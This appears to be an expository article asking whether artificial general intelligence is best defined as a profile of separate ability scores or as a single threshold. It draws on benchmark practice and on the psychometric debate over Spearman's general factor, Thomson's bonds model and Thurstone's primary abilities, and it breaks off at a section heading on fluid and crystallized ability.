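# Is artificial general intelligence a profile of abilities or a single threshold? The dispute and its history in psychology and AI

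## What a profile and a threshold are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system with broad abilities at about the human level or above. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". Most people in the field could accept that wording, but it leaves open which tasks count, which humans to compare against and how many tasks make "most".

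Some people treat AGI as a threshold, a line that a system has or has not crossed. Others treat it as a profile, with a separate score for each ability. Psychologists have argued since 1904 over whether human intelligence is one thing or many, and AI researchers have borrowed from both sides.

Companies have used the term AGI in both public claims and contracts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the September 2026 launch briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger, which Brockman described as no longer in force (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out to decision-makers that forecasters can give very different dates depending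 on which of the "family of related concepts" they mean. The European Union's AI Act regulates a neighbouring category, "general-purpose AI".

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* likens benchmarks to student exams. One example is ARC-AGI, which the engineer François Chollet released in 2019. A model sees a few grids of coloured squares and must work out the pattern and complete a new grid.

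A high score can be poor evidence of the ability a test is meant to measure. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test flexible reasoning, but the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Science News that it might only test how well a model recognises images. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

Researchers can tell whether an AI system's score of 80% is better or worse than a person's only if people have taken the same test. Those people are the human baseline, and researchers choose them in different ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults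 who have the skill in question, so they would compare its English writing with that of people fluent in English.

The choice of comparison group can decide the result. A mediocre translator from Finnish to Korean would outrank nearly everyone in a representative sample, since hardly anyone speaks both languages, but might rank near the bottom among the people who do.

Benchmark reports often give no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports from a toolkit for testing models that handle both images and text, and 52 of them gave no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, one gave the time limit for the people taking the test, and one gave the resolution of the screen they used. The audit covers only one branch of AI testing, but it is a good reason to ask which humans took the test when somebody calls a score "human-level".

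### The two definitions, with an example

An ability profile is a list of scores, one for each ability, that locates a system in a space of abilities as coordinates locate a point. For a system *s* and *k* abilities, the profile is

p(s) = (p₁(s), p₂(s), …, pₖ(s)),

where p₁(s) is the system's score on the first ability, p₂(s) its score on the second, and so on. Somebody has to choose the abilities, the tests and the scale before there is any profile to look at. Burnell and colleagues choose ten abilities, among them perception, reasoning, memory and social cognition. Their score for each is the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms.

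Under a threshold definition, a system is an AGI if it meets a stated condition and is not one otherwise. The condition need not list abilities. One of the nine earlier definitions that Morris and colleagues review comes from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires knowledge of jobs and their value, but no separate score for memory or vision.

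Here are two invented systems, scored by the percentage of a human sample that each outperforms:

| | Mathematics | Remembering new information | Interpreting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 20 | 60 |
| System B | 70 | 65 | 55 |

We can use the profiles to compare the systems on each ability. System A is 25 points better at mathematics and slightly better with images, while System B is much better at remembering what it has just learned. That is a reason to prefer B as a tutor that keeps track of a pupil's mistakes over a term, and A for solving a hard integral.

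The table doesn't show which system is more intelligent, because it doesn't include how many points of mathematics a point of memory is worth. Answering that question requires an aggregation rule, which turns a profile into one number or one verdict, and reasonable rules can disagree. If A were ahead in all three columns, every rule that never penalises a higher score would place A at least level with B. Profiles alone can rank two systems only when one is at least as good as the other at everything.

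Suppose the threshold for AGI is outperforming at least half of the human sample on *every* ability in the table. Then B is an AGI and A is not. If "every" is changed to "most", both are. Under the stricter wording, B would lose its status if its image score slipped from 55 to 49, a change few users would notice, while A could raise its memory score from 20 to 49 and still not qualify. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls such details hidden parameters. On this account, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three of them unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

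A profile and a threshold are therefore compatible, because a threshold can be a boundary drawn through the space of abilities, with the AGIs on one side. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses both. It scores ten abilities at up to 10 points each, adds up the points, and reserves the name AGI for a total of 100%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%. A system's profile and the threshold are enough to work out whether it is an AGI, but the verdict "not an AGI" doesn't show what the system is good at. People dispute whether the word "AGI" should stand for the profile or the threshold, and whether any boundary through the space of abilities deserves the importance people give it.

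### Breadth, level, correlation and cut-off

People arguing about AGI often conflate four things. Breadth is how many abilities a system has. Level is how good it is at each of them. Correlation is whether systems that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others. The cut-off is the point at which someone decides to count a system as AGI.

A system's breadth and level of ability can vary independently. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were general though "barely articulate", as Musser (2026) puts it in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Morris and colleagues classify systems on both dimensions, calling level "performance" and breadth "generality". They classify the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but at the lowest level of AI performance.

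Still, counting a system's abilities requires deciding how good it must be for an ability to count. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this when they define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level. The choice of level can change which of the two invented systems is broader. If an ability counts once a system outperforms half of the sample, A has two abilities and B has three. If the system must outperform nine people in ten, A has one and B has none.

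The count also depends on how one sorts tasks into abilities. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents, here called X and Y, that attempt six tasks of four pass-or-fail items each. Both average 0.625. X looks more general because it gets something right on every task, while Y fails two tasks completely. But sorting the same 24 items into four subject domains shows that X failed every item in one domain. Y does consistently well on the easy items, and its performance falls sharply as they get harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that a general agent solves the whole range of tasks up to a given difficulty. They treat the level of difficulty an agent can reach as a separate quantity, its capability.

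A single system has a breadth and a level, but correlation between abilities can only be measured across a population. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) summarises research on people in which the average correlation between a wide array of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists express what the tests have in common as a single variable, the general factor or *g*.

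The correlations between abilities across a group of systems don't show how broad or capable those systems are. If a hundred systems all did everything superbly, and their small remaining differences were scattered at random across abilities, the correlations would be near zero even though every system was broad and capable. If a hundred systems were all weak, but those slightly better at arithmetic were also slightly better at reading, drawing and everything else, the correlations would be very strong, yet no one would call any of them an AGI.

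Someone has to choose the cut-off, because measurement alone doesn't determine it. Morris and colleagues put their "Competent AGI", the stage they think best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across all ten of their abilities. Two people could agree on every system's scores and still disagree about which standard to use. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term AGI popular, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". That slightly overstates the case, since a cut-off at the level of a competent worker is clearly useful to somebody who wants to know when machines could replace workers. But that cut-off is justified by its use, so other uses may call for different cut-offs.

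### What "general" means in AI and in psychology

In most writing about AI, "general" refers to breadth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, rather than specialise in one function or domain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) tests legal definitions against six features, one of which is performing a variety of tasks. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" usually refers to a level of ability as well as breadth. Ilić and Gignac observe that computer scientists and the public commonly use it to mean human-level intelligence.

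AI researchers use "generality" more loosely than this suggests. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, count eight notions of generality in machine learning. These include variety of tasks, success on data that was not in the training set, variety in the kinds of input and output, and performance that surprises people.

In psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities "and not simply the number of abilities", as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer finds it surprising that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to psychometrics, which already had a definition.

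The two senses require different evidence. Showing that one model can pass examinations in law, medicine and programming demonstrates breadth, but not that these abilities share a common factor. If a researcher finds strong correlations across fifty models, they reveal something about how the models differ from one another, but they do not alone establish that any of the fifty is an AGI.

### Three positions

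People who hold that AGI is a threshold want a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is AGI. They may define the threshold by performance on economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does, or by a percentile of human performance. A contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a threshold because the people it binds have to know whether AGI has arrived.

People who think AGI is a profile, or at least that reporting a profile is more informative, want to keep the scores for each ability separate. Burnell and colleagues propose a "cognitive profile" for each system and describe what different patterns would suggest. For instance, a system that scores below the human median on even one of their ten abilities is likely to struggle in at least some real-world settings, however well it does on the other nine.

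A third group would drop the concept, for differing reasons. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as the goal of AI research because a shared word gives a false impression of shared aims. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, grants that the term was useful while every AI system was far from meeting any definition of it. If abilities had then improved evenly, Toner argues, systems might have met all the rival definitions at about the same time. But AI abilities turned out to be jagged, meaning very high in some areas and very low in others compared with people, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another.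 Toner would rather that people name the specific event they mean, such as the full automation of AI research.

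## Spearman's general factor and what it measures

The case for treating intelligence as one quantity goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Experimental psychologists of his time worked largely on simple laboratory tasks, such as telling two musical notes apart, but hardly anyone had shown that these tasks had much to do with intelligence in ordinary life. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman tried to find out how closely the two were connected.

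### Spearman's experiments

Spearman tested 123 people in and around two schools: 60 children at a village school in Berkshire, the boys of a preparatory school that mostly trained pupils for Harrow, and 26 adults. He measured how well they could tell apart sounds, shades of grey and weights. For sound he used a monochord, an instrument with one string, and narrowed the gap between two notes until the child could pick the higher one only about eight times in ten.

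Intelligence was harder to measure. Spearman used examination results, both raw and adjusted for age, teachers' opinions, and the children's reputation for common sense. To measure common sense, he asked the oldest girl in the village group to rank the others by "sharpness and common sense out of school", and then asked the second oldest child for a separate list.

Among the 24 oldest village children, Spearman compared three senses with three rankings of intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.38. He thought the true relation was much stronger, because errors in measuring either thing weaken the correlation between them. To correct for this, he divided the observed correlation by a number that reflects how well each kind of measurement agrees with itself:

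true r = r(x, y) / √(r(x, x′) × r(y, y′)),

where x and x′ are two separate measurements of one thing, and y and y′ two separate measurements of the other.

Spearman checked the formula with a shooting experiment. A man and a woman each fired several times at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's results correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, since both often missed. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, which is correct because they had aimed at the same bands.

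When Spearman applied the formula to the village children, the correlation rose from 0.38 to about 1. He concluded that whatever the three senses had in common was also what the rankings of intelligence had in common. A sample of 24 children is small for such a strong conclusion. The result also depends heavily on the correlation among the three senses, which was only 0.25. If it had been 0.35, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87. At the preparatory school the formula gave 1.04, which is impossible for a real correlation, and Spearman averaged it with a lower figure from a second formula.

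Spearman also had to explain why a much larger study at Columbia University had found an average correlation of 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' marks. He blamed the narrow range of ability among university students and the hurried testing. The Columbia researchers had given each student 22 tests and recorded the shape of their nose and ears, all in 45 minutes.

His best-known table comes from the 22 boys at the preparatory school who were taking music lessons. "Pitch" here means telling notes apart.

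| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

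Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Spearman was more struck that the correlations get smaller, with few exceptions, from left to right and from top to bottom. Even musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with telling notes apart (0.40).

Spearman's explanation became known as the two-factor theory. It holds that each test draws on "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" common to all intellectual activity, and on a second factor specific to that test. Tests differ in how much they depend on the common function. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated that it accounted for 99% of the differences between boys in classics, about half in music and about a fifth in judging weights. He left open what the common function was.

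He also found an exception when he compared two tests of Latin with two tests of French. The corrected correlation was 0.86 rather than 1, so each pair shared something that the other lacked. Later theories, such as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, account for this with a layer of broad abilities between single tests and the general factor.

Twenty-two boys are too few to establish any of this. By the usual modern calculation, a correlation of 0.40 in a group that small is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.70. The paper matters because later researchers found the same pattern in far larger groups, and because Spearman's explanation led to a prediction they could check.

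### How one factor produces a table of correlations

Suppose four tests all depend on a single general factor, *g*. Each person's score on a test, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, is then

z = λg + s.

Here *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, on the same kind of scale. The loading, λ, is the test's correlation with *g*. The remainder, s, is specific to that test and includes measurement error. The specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other.

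To get the correlation between two tests, multiply each person's two scores together and take the average over everyone. The product has four terms:

λ₁λ₂g² + λ₁gs₂ + λ₂gs₁ + s₁s₂.

Spearman's model treats a standardized test score as λg + s, where g is the general factor, λ is the test's loading on g, and s is the part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is the average of the product of their scores, (λ₁g + s₁)(λ₂g + s₂), which expands to λ₁λ₂g² + λ₁gs₂ + λ₂gs₁ + s₁s₂. The last three terms average to zero because g, s₁ and s₂ have means of zero and are uncorrelated with each other. The average of g² is 1 because g is scaled to have a variance of 1. That leaves λ₁λ₂, so the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

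Let the loadings be 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory. The correlations are:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

The numbers fall to the right and downwards, as in Spearman's table. They also obey a stricter rule. There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs, and each gives a product of two correlations:

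- vocabulary–arithmetic and puzzles–memory: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- vocabulary–puzzles and arithmetic–memory: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary–memory and arithmetic–puzzles: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The three products are equal because each one contains all four loadings once. Spearman later used this equality to test his theory, in what is called the tetrad test after the groups of four.

In practice, researchers know the correlations and want the loadings. Here they could multiply vocabulary's correlation with arithmetic (0.56) by its correlation with puzzles (0.48), then divide by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles (0.42). The result is 0.64, and its square root, 0.8, is vocabulary's loading. Factor analysis, the family of statistical methods that grew out of this idea, explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, called factors, and allows for chance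 error.

The tetrad test can fail. Suppose the puzzles and the memory test both use pictures, and this raises their correlation from 0.30 to 0.50. The first product becomes 0.28, while the other two stay at 0.168. A single factor can no longer explain the table, so a researcher would have to add another for whatever the two picture tests share.

Spearman's own figures come fairly close to passing this test. For classics, English, pitch and music, the three products are 0.312, 0.337 and 0.340. For the four school subjects, they are 0.531, 0.523 and 0.469. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample of 22 boys.

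Passing the test doesn't prove that the correlations have a single cause, since other arrangements can produce the same correlations. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson constructed one such arrangement and doubted that *g* was more than a mathematical artefact, as Tredoux (2025) recounts in *A Gaggle of Gs*.

### The evidence for *g*

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for. In the four-test example the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of 43.5%. Researchers often report the share captured by the first principal component instead. This component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the total variation in scores as possible, including some that is specific to single tests. For the same four tests, this share is 57%.

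The gap is about as large in real data. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports 55% for the first component and 40% for a general factor on the same tests, which were taken by volunteers in a large British health study. Krakauer and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* both give 40% to 60% as the usual range for the first component in human test batteries. Even four completely unrelated tests would yield 25%, so the figure means little without the number of tests.

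The positive manifold is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that when 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, all 55 pairwise correlations were positive. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, gathered 97 samples with 52,340 people. A single factor emerged from 71 of the samples. In 23 of the other 26, several correlated factors emerged, and one higher factor accounted for their correlations. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variation on average, much as in Western samples. The Psychologist cautions that finding a general factor in every dataset doesn't prove that it is the same one each time.

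Researchers can test whether *g* depends on the choice of tests by giving the same people several different batteries. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave 42 tests from three batteries to 436 adults, most of them twins raised apart or the relatives and spouses of such twins. Different groups of psychologists had designed the batteries, with different ideas about what mattered. The *g* factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

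This is better evidence than analysing one battery in several ways would have given. When tests all correlate positively, almost any two weighted sums of the same tests will agree closely as long as the weights are positive, but such agreement is not guaranteed between batteries with no tests in common. However, these correlations are between estimated factors, with measurement error removed, and people's actual scores would agree less well.

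The agreement also depends on the variety of tests in each battery. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeats the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were at least 0.95, except for some involving a battery of only four similar pattern-completion tasks, where the lowest was 0.77. *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests the same?* (2013), by Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues, reports three correlations above 0.95 and two of 0.89 and 0.92. A broad enough battery seems to rank people in much the same way whichever tests it contains.

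Johnson and colleagues suggest that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability. They warn against treating the rest as noise, because the same remaining differences appear in other test batteries. In their data, the tests' loadings on *g* ranged from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree.

### Predicting school and work

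Scores on *g* also predict school performance. In two large samples of children and teenagers, the general factor in ability tests correlated at 0.83 on average with the general factor in tests of school achievement. This may be partly because both kinds of test reward a good vocabulary. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* cites a finding by the psychologist Arthur Jensen that, within a widely used adult intelligence test, the parts with higher *g* loadings predicted school grades better.

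The figures for work are more disputed. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) argues that general ability predicts both the level of job people reach and how well they do it, better than any other trait or experience does. For years the standard estimate of its correlation with job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review. A 2022 reanalysis lowered this to 0.31, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) puts it at 0.22 in data from this century. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so general ability would account for about 26% of the differences in performance at 0.51 and about 5% at 0.22.

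Much of the disagreement is about one statistical correction. Employers can rate only the people they hired. If they hired mostly high scorers, their staff's scores will be bunched together, and the correlation between scores and ratings will be lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. The newer estimates rest on the view that earlier researchers adjusted far too much. Critics think the newer adjustments are too small, and doubt that a supervisor's rating is a good measure of someone's work in the first place. Even the lowest estimate, 0.22, is a positive correlation, but it is a weak basis for judging any one applicant.

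Narrower abilities may also predict more than researchers used to think. *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* suggests that earlier studies found little benefit in measuring them because those studies mostly looked at the abilities that overlap most with *g*.

### What *g* does not supply

Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) explain the two main readings in *More than "just 1 g"?*. On a "reflective" reading, *g* is something real in people that causes their scores to rise and fall together. On a "formative" reading, *g* summarises the scores and causes nothing, as a price index summarises the prices of bread and petrol without raising either. Sarraf and colleagues argue that there are two general factors, one of each kind. The evidence in the last two sections fits either reading. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*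 calls *g* a universal finding but says its cause is still a mystery.

On both readings, *g* describes differences between people. According to the *g factor (psychometrics)* article, it is not meaningful to say that an individual's abilities consist of *g* to any particular extent. *g* can account for half of the variation in a battery of tests without half of anyone's mind being general. Nearly all of the 42 tests that Johnson and colleagues gave required people to understand instructions. Presumably everyone in the study could do that well enough, so this ability would have contributed almost nothing to *g*, even though nobody could have taken the tests without it. Factor analysis would therefore give an engineer a very incomplete list of the parts a mind needs.

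An IQ score also measures a person's standing in a group. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* describes a typical way to calculate an IQ-like score: take the first component of the test scores, standardise it, multiply by 15 and add 100. The average person in the group gets 100, and someone one standard deviation above average gets 115. If everyone's performance improved by the same amount and psychologists standardised the scores again, nobody's IQ would change.

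The choice of group therefore affects the number. The adults Johnson and colleagues studied had an average IQ of 118.5 by 1955 norms, although they were tested from 1979 to 2000. That average alone doesn't show whether they were more able than their contemporaries or whether the norms were out of date.

The scale also has no true zero. An IQ of 0 is a score 6.67 standard deviations below the average, not an absence of intelligence. For the same reason, someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

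Spearman's theory sets no level at which intelligence becomes general. The equation z = λg + s is the same for people at the bottom and top of the scale. Psychologists do draw lines on the scale, such as the score of about 70 used in diagnosing intellectual disability, but they choose these for practical purposes. A general factor is also not a sign of human-level ability. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports signs of one in pigeons, and Krakauer cites similar evidence for mice.

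### Does human *g* imply a threshold for AGI?

It is tempting to argue that humans have *g*, so general intelligence must be one quantity, and an AGI must be a machine with enough of it. That argument needs five claims:

1. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and one factor summarises much of this pattern.
2. That factor is a single thing that causes people's scores.
3. AI systems differ from one another in the same way that people do.
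4. A system is general to the extent that it has a lot of this quantity.
5. There is an amount of the quantity at which intelligence becomes general.

The claim about human test scores is true and very strongly supported. For the reasons above, it is unsettled whether the factor is a single cause. The factor can usefully summarize people's abilities even if it isn't one, but the idea that intelligence is a substance machines could have more or less of depends on a single cause.

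Researchers have to test for a general factor in AI systems separately from people. An employer who learns that an applicant came top in a difficult law exam can reasonably guess that the applicant is also above average at arithmetic, because the two abilities are correlated in people. The same guess about an AI system is reasonable only if the abilities are also correlated in AI systems, which researchers have to establish by factor-analysing those systems' test scores. Even if they are correlated, the cause may be different. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, which by itself makes scores on different tests rise together.

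The claim that generality is an amount of *g* confuses what "general" means in psychology with what it means in AI. In the four-test example, each person's total is the sum of their scores, each multiplied by the test's loading. A person one standard deviation above average in vocabulary and arithmetic, and one below in puzzles and memory, gets 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4. A person about 0.15 standard deviations above average on all four tests also gets 0.4. If "general" means being able to do many different things, these two people are not equally general, even though their totals are the same.

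The claim about a threshold has the least support. Spearman's theory doesn't predict one, and the human evidence for *g* doesn't show one. People discovered that water at normal pressure boils at 100°C by watching water, and couldn't have worked it out from the fact that temperature is a single quantity. Somebody might similarly discover that systems above a certain level of general ability can suddenly do something new, such as learning any job without help, and that would be a good reason to draw a line there.

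So the argument fails, but a threshold definition of AGI doesn't depend on it. One could apply the definition in OpenAI's charter even if human abilities were uncorrelated.

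## Rival accounts in psychology: many abilities, overlapping processes and hierarchies

Spearman's critics accepted that scores on mental tests rise and fall together. Godfrey Thomson doubted that a single ability was the cause, and L. L. Thurstone thought that describing the data required more than one factor. Most later psychologists have arranged several abilities in a hierarchy, usually with *g* at the top, but still disagree about whether *g* is anything more than a convenient total.

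### Thomson's dice

Thomson, a British educational psychologist, wrote his first reply to Spearman in 1914, but both men's military work delayed its publication. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to simulate schoolchildren's test scores. Each die stood for one small influence on the scores, and a pupil's mark on a test was the total of that test's dice. Two tests that share dice will correlate because a high throw on a shared die raises both marks. The expected correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' dice counts. One test had 20 dice and another had 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or about 0.24.

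Thomson set up ten tests with 145 dice. Of these, 109 belonged to one test each. The other 36 belonged to several tests, but never to more than five, so there was no general factor. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each imaginary boy. Thomson then applied the criterion Spearman was using at the time to detect a general factor. A result close to 1 counted as proof, and Thomson got 1.04.

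Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random, but replied that Spearman's criterion would wrongly accept this arrangement and many others, so passing it proved nothing. He estimated that it would take more than a thousand pupils to tell his table of correlations from one with a real general factor, and most of the studies Spearman relied on were about as small as Thomson's own class of 36. Thomson thought the mathematics left the existence of general ability "an entirely open question".

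### A mind made of many small parts

In Thomson's later work, the overlap between tests arose by chance. *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951) describes the mind as a large pool of small elements, which he called bonds. He left open what they were, though he suspected they had something to do with nerve cells. Each test draws on a random sample of the pool, and some tests need a larger sample than others.

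Suppose the pool has N bonds, one test uses a share p₁ of them, and another uses a share p₂. The two tests will then have about p₁p₂N bonds in common. Dividing this overlap by the square root of the product of the two totals, as with the dice, gives

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

Take the four invented tests from the discussion of Spearman, and let vocabulary use 64% of the bonds, arithmetic 49%, puzzles 36% and memory 25%. In a pool of 10,000, vocabulary uses 6,400 bonds and arithmetic 4,900, and they share about 3,136. The correlation is 3,136/√(6,400 × 4,900), which is 0.56. The other five are:

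- vocabulary–puzzles: √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48
- vocabulary–memory: √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40
- arithmetic–puzzles: √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42
- arithmetic–memory: √(0.49 × 0.25) = 0.35
- puzzles–memory: √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30

These are exactly the correlations that a single general factor produced with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so they also pass Spearman's tetrad test. About 282 of the 10,000 bonds happen to take part in all four tests, but they are too few to explain the table, because on their own they would give vocabulary and arithmetic a correlation of 0.05.

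The two models differ in how much of the variation in each test is specific to that test. With one general factor, an average of 56.5% is specific. With bonds, the average is only about 17%, because most of the bonds used in one test are also used in at least one other. Thomson considered such large specific parts a weakness of factor theories.

Tredoux objects that Thomson's bonds are general ability cut into pieces, since any bond can help with any test. The objection has some merit, because the total strength of a person's bonds would correlate with vocabulary at √0.64, or 0.8, and with arithmetic at 0.7, just as *g* does. But nothing in Thomson's model makes the bonds strong or weak together, so strengthening one would raise the total slightly without changing the other 9,999. Tredoux also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would organize its bonds to solve a problem that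 takes several steps, and this is harder to answer.

Spearman also objected that some pairs of tests correlate at about 0.75, which by Thomson's formula seems to mean that each test uses most of the mind. Thomson replied that two similar tests might instead draw heavily on the same region of the mind. This is plausible, but it makes the theory less simple. If the mind has regions, tests that use the same region will correlate more strongly with each other than with other tests, and one general factor won't be enough to describe the correlations.

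### Thurstone's primary abilities

Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, developed a method for finding such clusters of tests by extracting several factors and then rotating them. Spearman's method could deal with the clusters only indirectly, which Thurstone called "a serious limitation" in *Multiple Factor Analysis*.

In factor analysis, many different positions of the factor axes reproduce the correlations between tests equally well. Rotating the axes is like redrawing the grid on a map. The tests, like towns, stay where they are, but their coordinates change.

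Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.64, two spatial tests also correlate at 0.64, and every verbal test correlates with every spatial test at 0.32. Two factors can explain this, and here are three ways to place the axes:

| Axes | Loadings of each verbal test | Loadings of each spatial test |
|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 0.69 and 0.40 | 0.69 and −0.40 |
| Rotated, at right angles | 0.77 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.77 |
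| Rotated, 60° apart | 0.80 and 0 | 0 and 0.80 |

Before rotation, one factor looks like *g* and the other separates verbal tests from spatial ones. Thurstone preferred what he called simple structure, in which each test loads highly on as few factors as possible and near zero on the others. He thought such factors were more likely to correspond to real abilities.

Axes at right angles represent uncorrelated factors. They cannot give a simple structure here, because each verbal test still loads 0.21 on the spatial factor. Removing that loading requires moving the axes closer together, to 60°, and factors at that angle correlate at 0.5. Thurstone's factors correlated for the same reason. When all the tests correlate positively, the clusters lie less than 90° apart, and so do any axes that run through them. A researcher can then factor-analyse the correlations between the factors, which brings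 back a general factor one level up.

In his first large study, published in 1938, Thurstone gave 56 tests to college student volunteers. Thurstone and Thurstone then gave 60 tests to 1,154 eighth-grade children in Chicago over eleven one-hour sessions, and reported the results in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941). They considered six abilities well established: verbal comprehension, word fluency, spatial thinking, number, memorizing and inductive reasoning. They dropped a seventh, deductive reasoning, because it did not reappear in repeated studies.

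Some of the distinctions were surprisingly clear. A vocabulary test in which children ticked the right synonym loaded 0.68 on verbal comprehension and close to zero on word fluency. Another test, which asked them to write three synonyms for an easy word, loaded 0.51 on word fluency and close to zero on verbal comprehension.

The abilities were correlated, and the Thurstones found a general factor above them, most closely related to inductive reasoning. They accepted that it might be Spearman's general factor. Holzinger and Harman (1938) had already reanalysed Thurstone's test battery with a method that includes a general factor from the start, and the narrower factors they found agreed closely with Thurstone's descriptions. By then, much of the disagreement was about whether the general factor or the narrower ones deserved more attention.

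The Thurstones wanted schools to describe each child by a "mental profile" of six scores. They did not object to an IQ as an average, but thought it was a mistake to suppose that it measured one basic function. They also warned that what a test measures depends on who takes it. A vocabulary test might measure verbal comprehension in schoolchildren but only speed in college graduates, because the graduates would know all the words.

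### Fluid and crystallized ability

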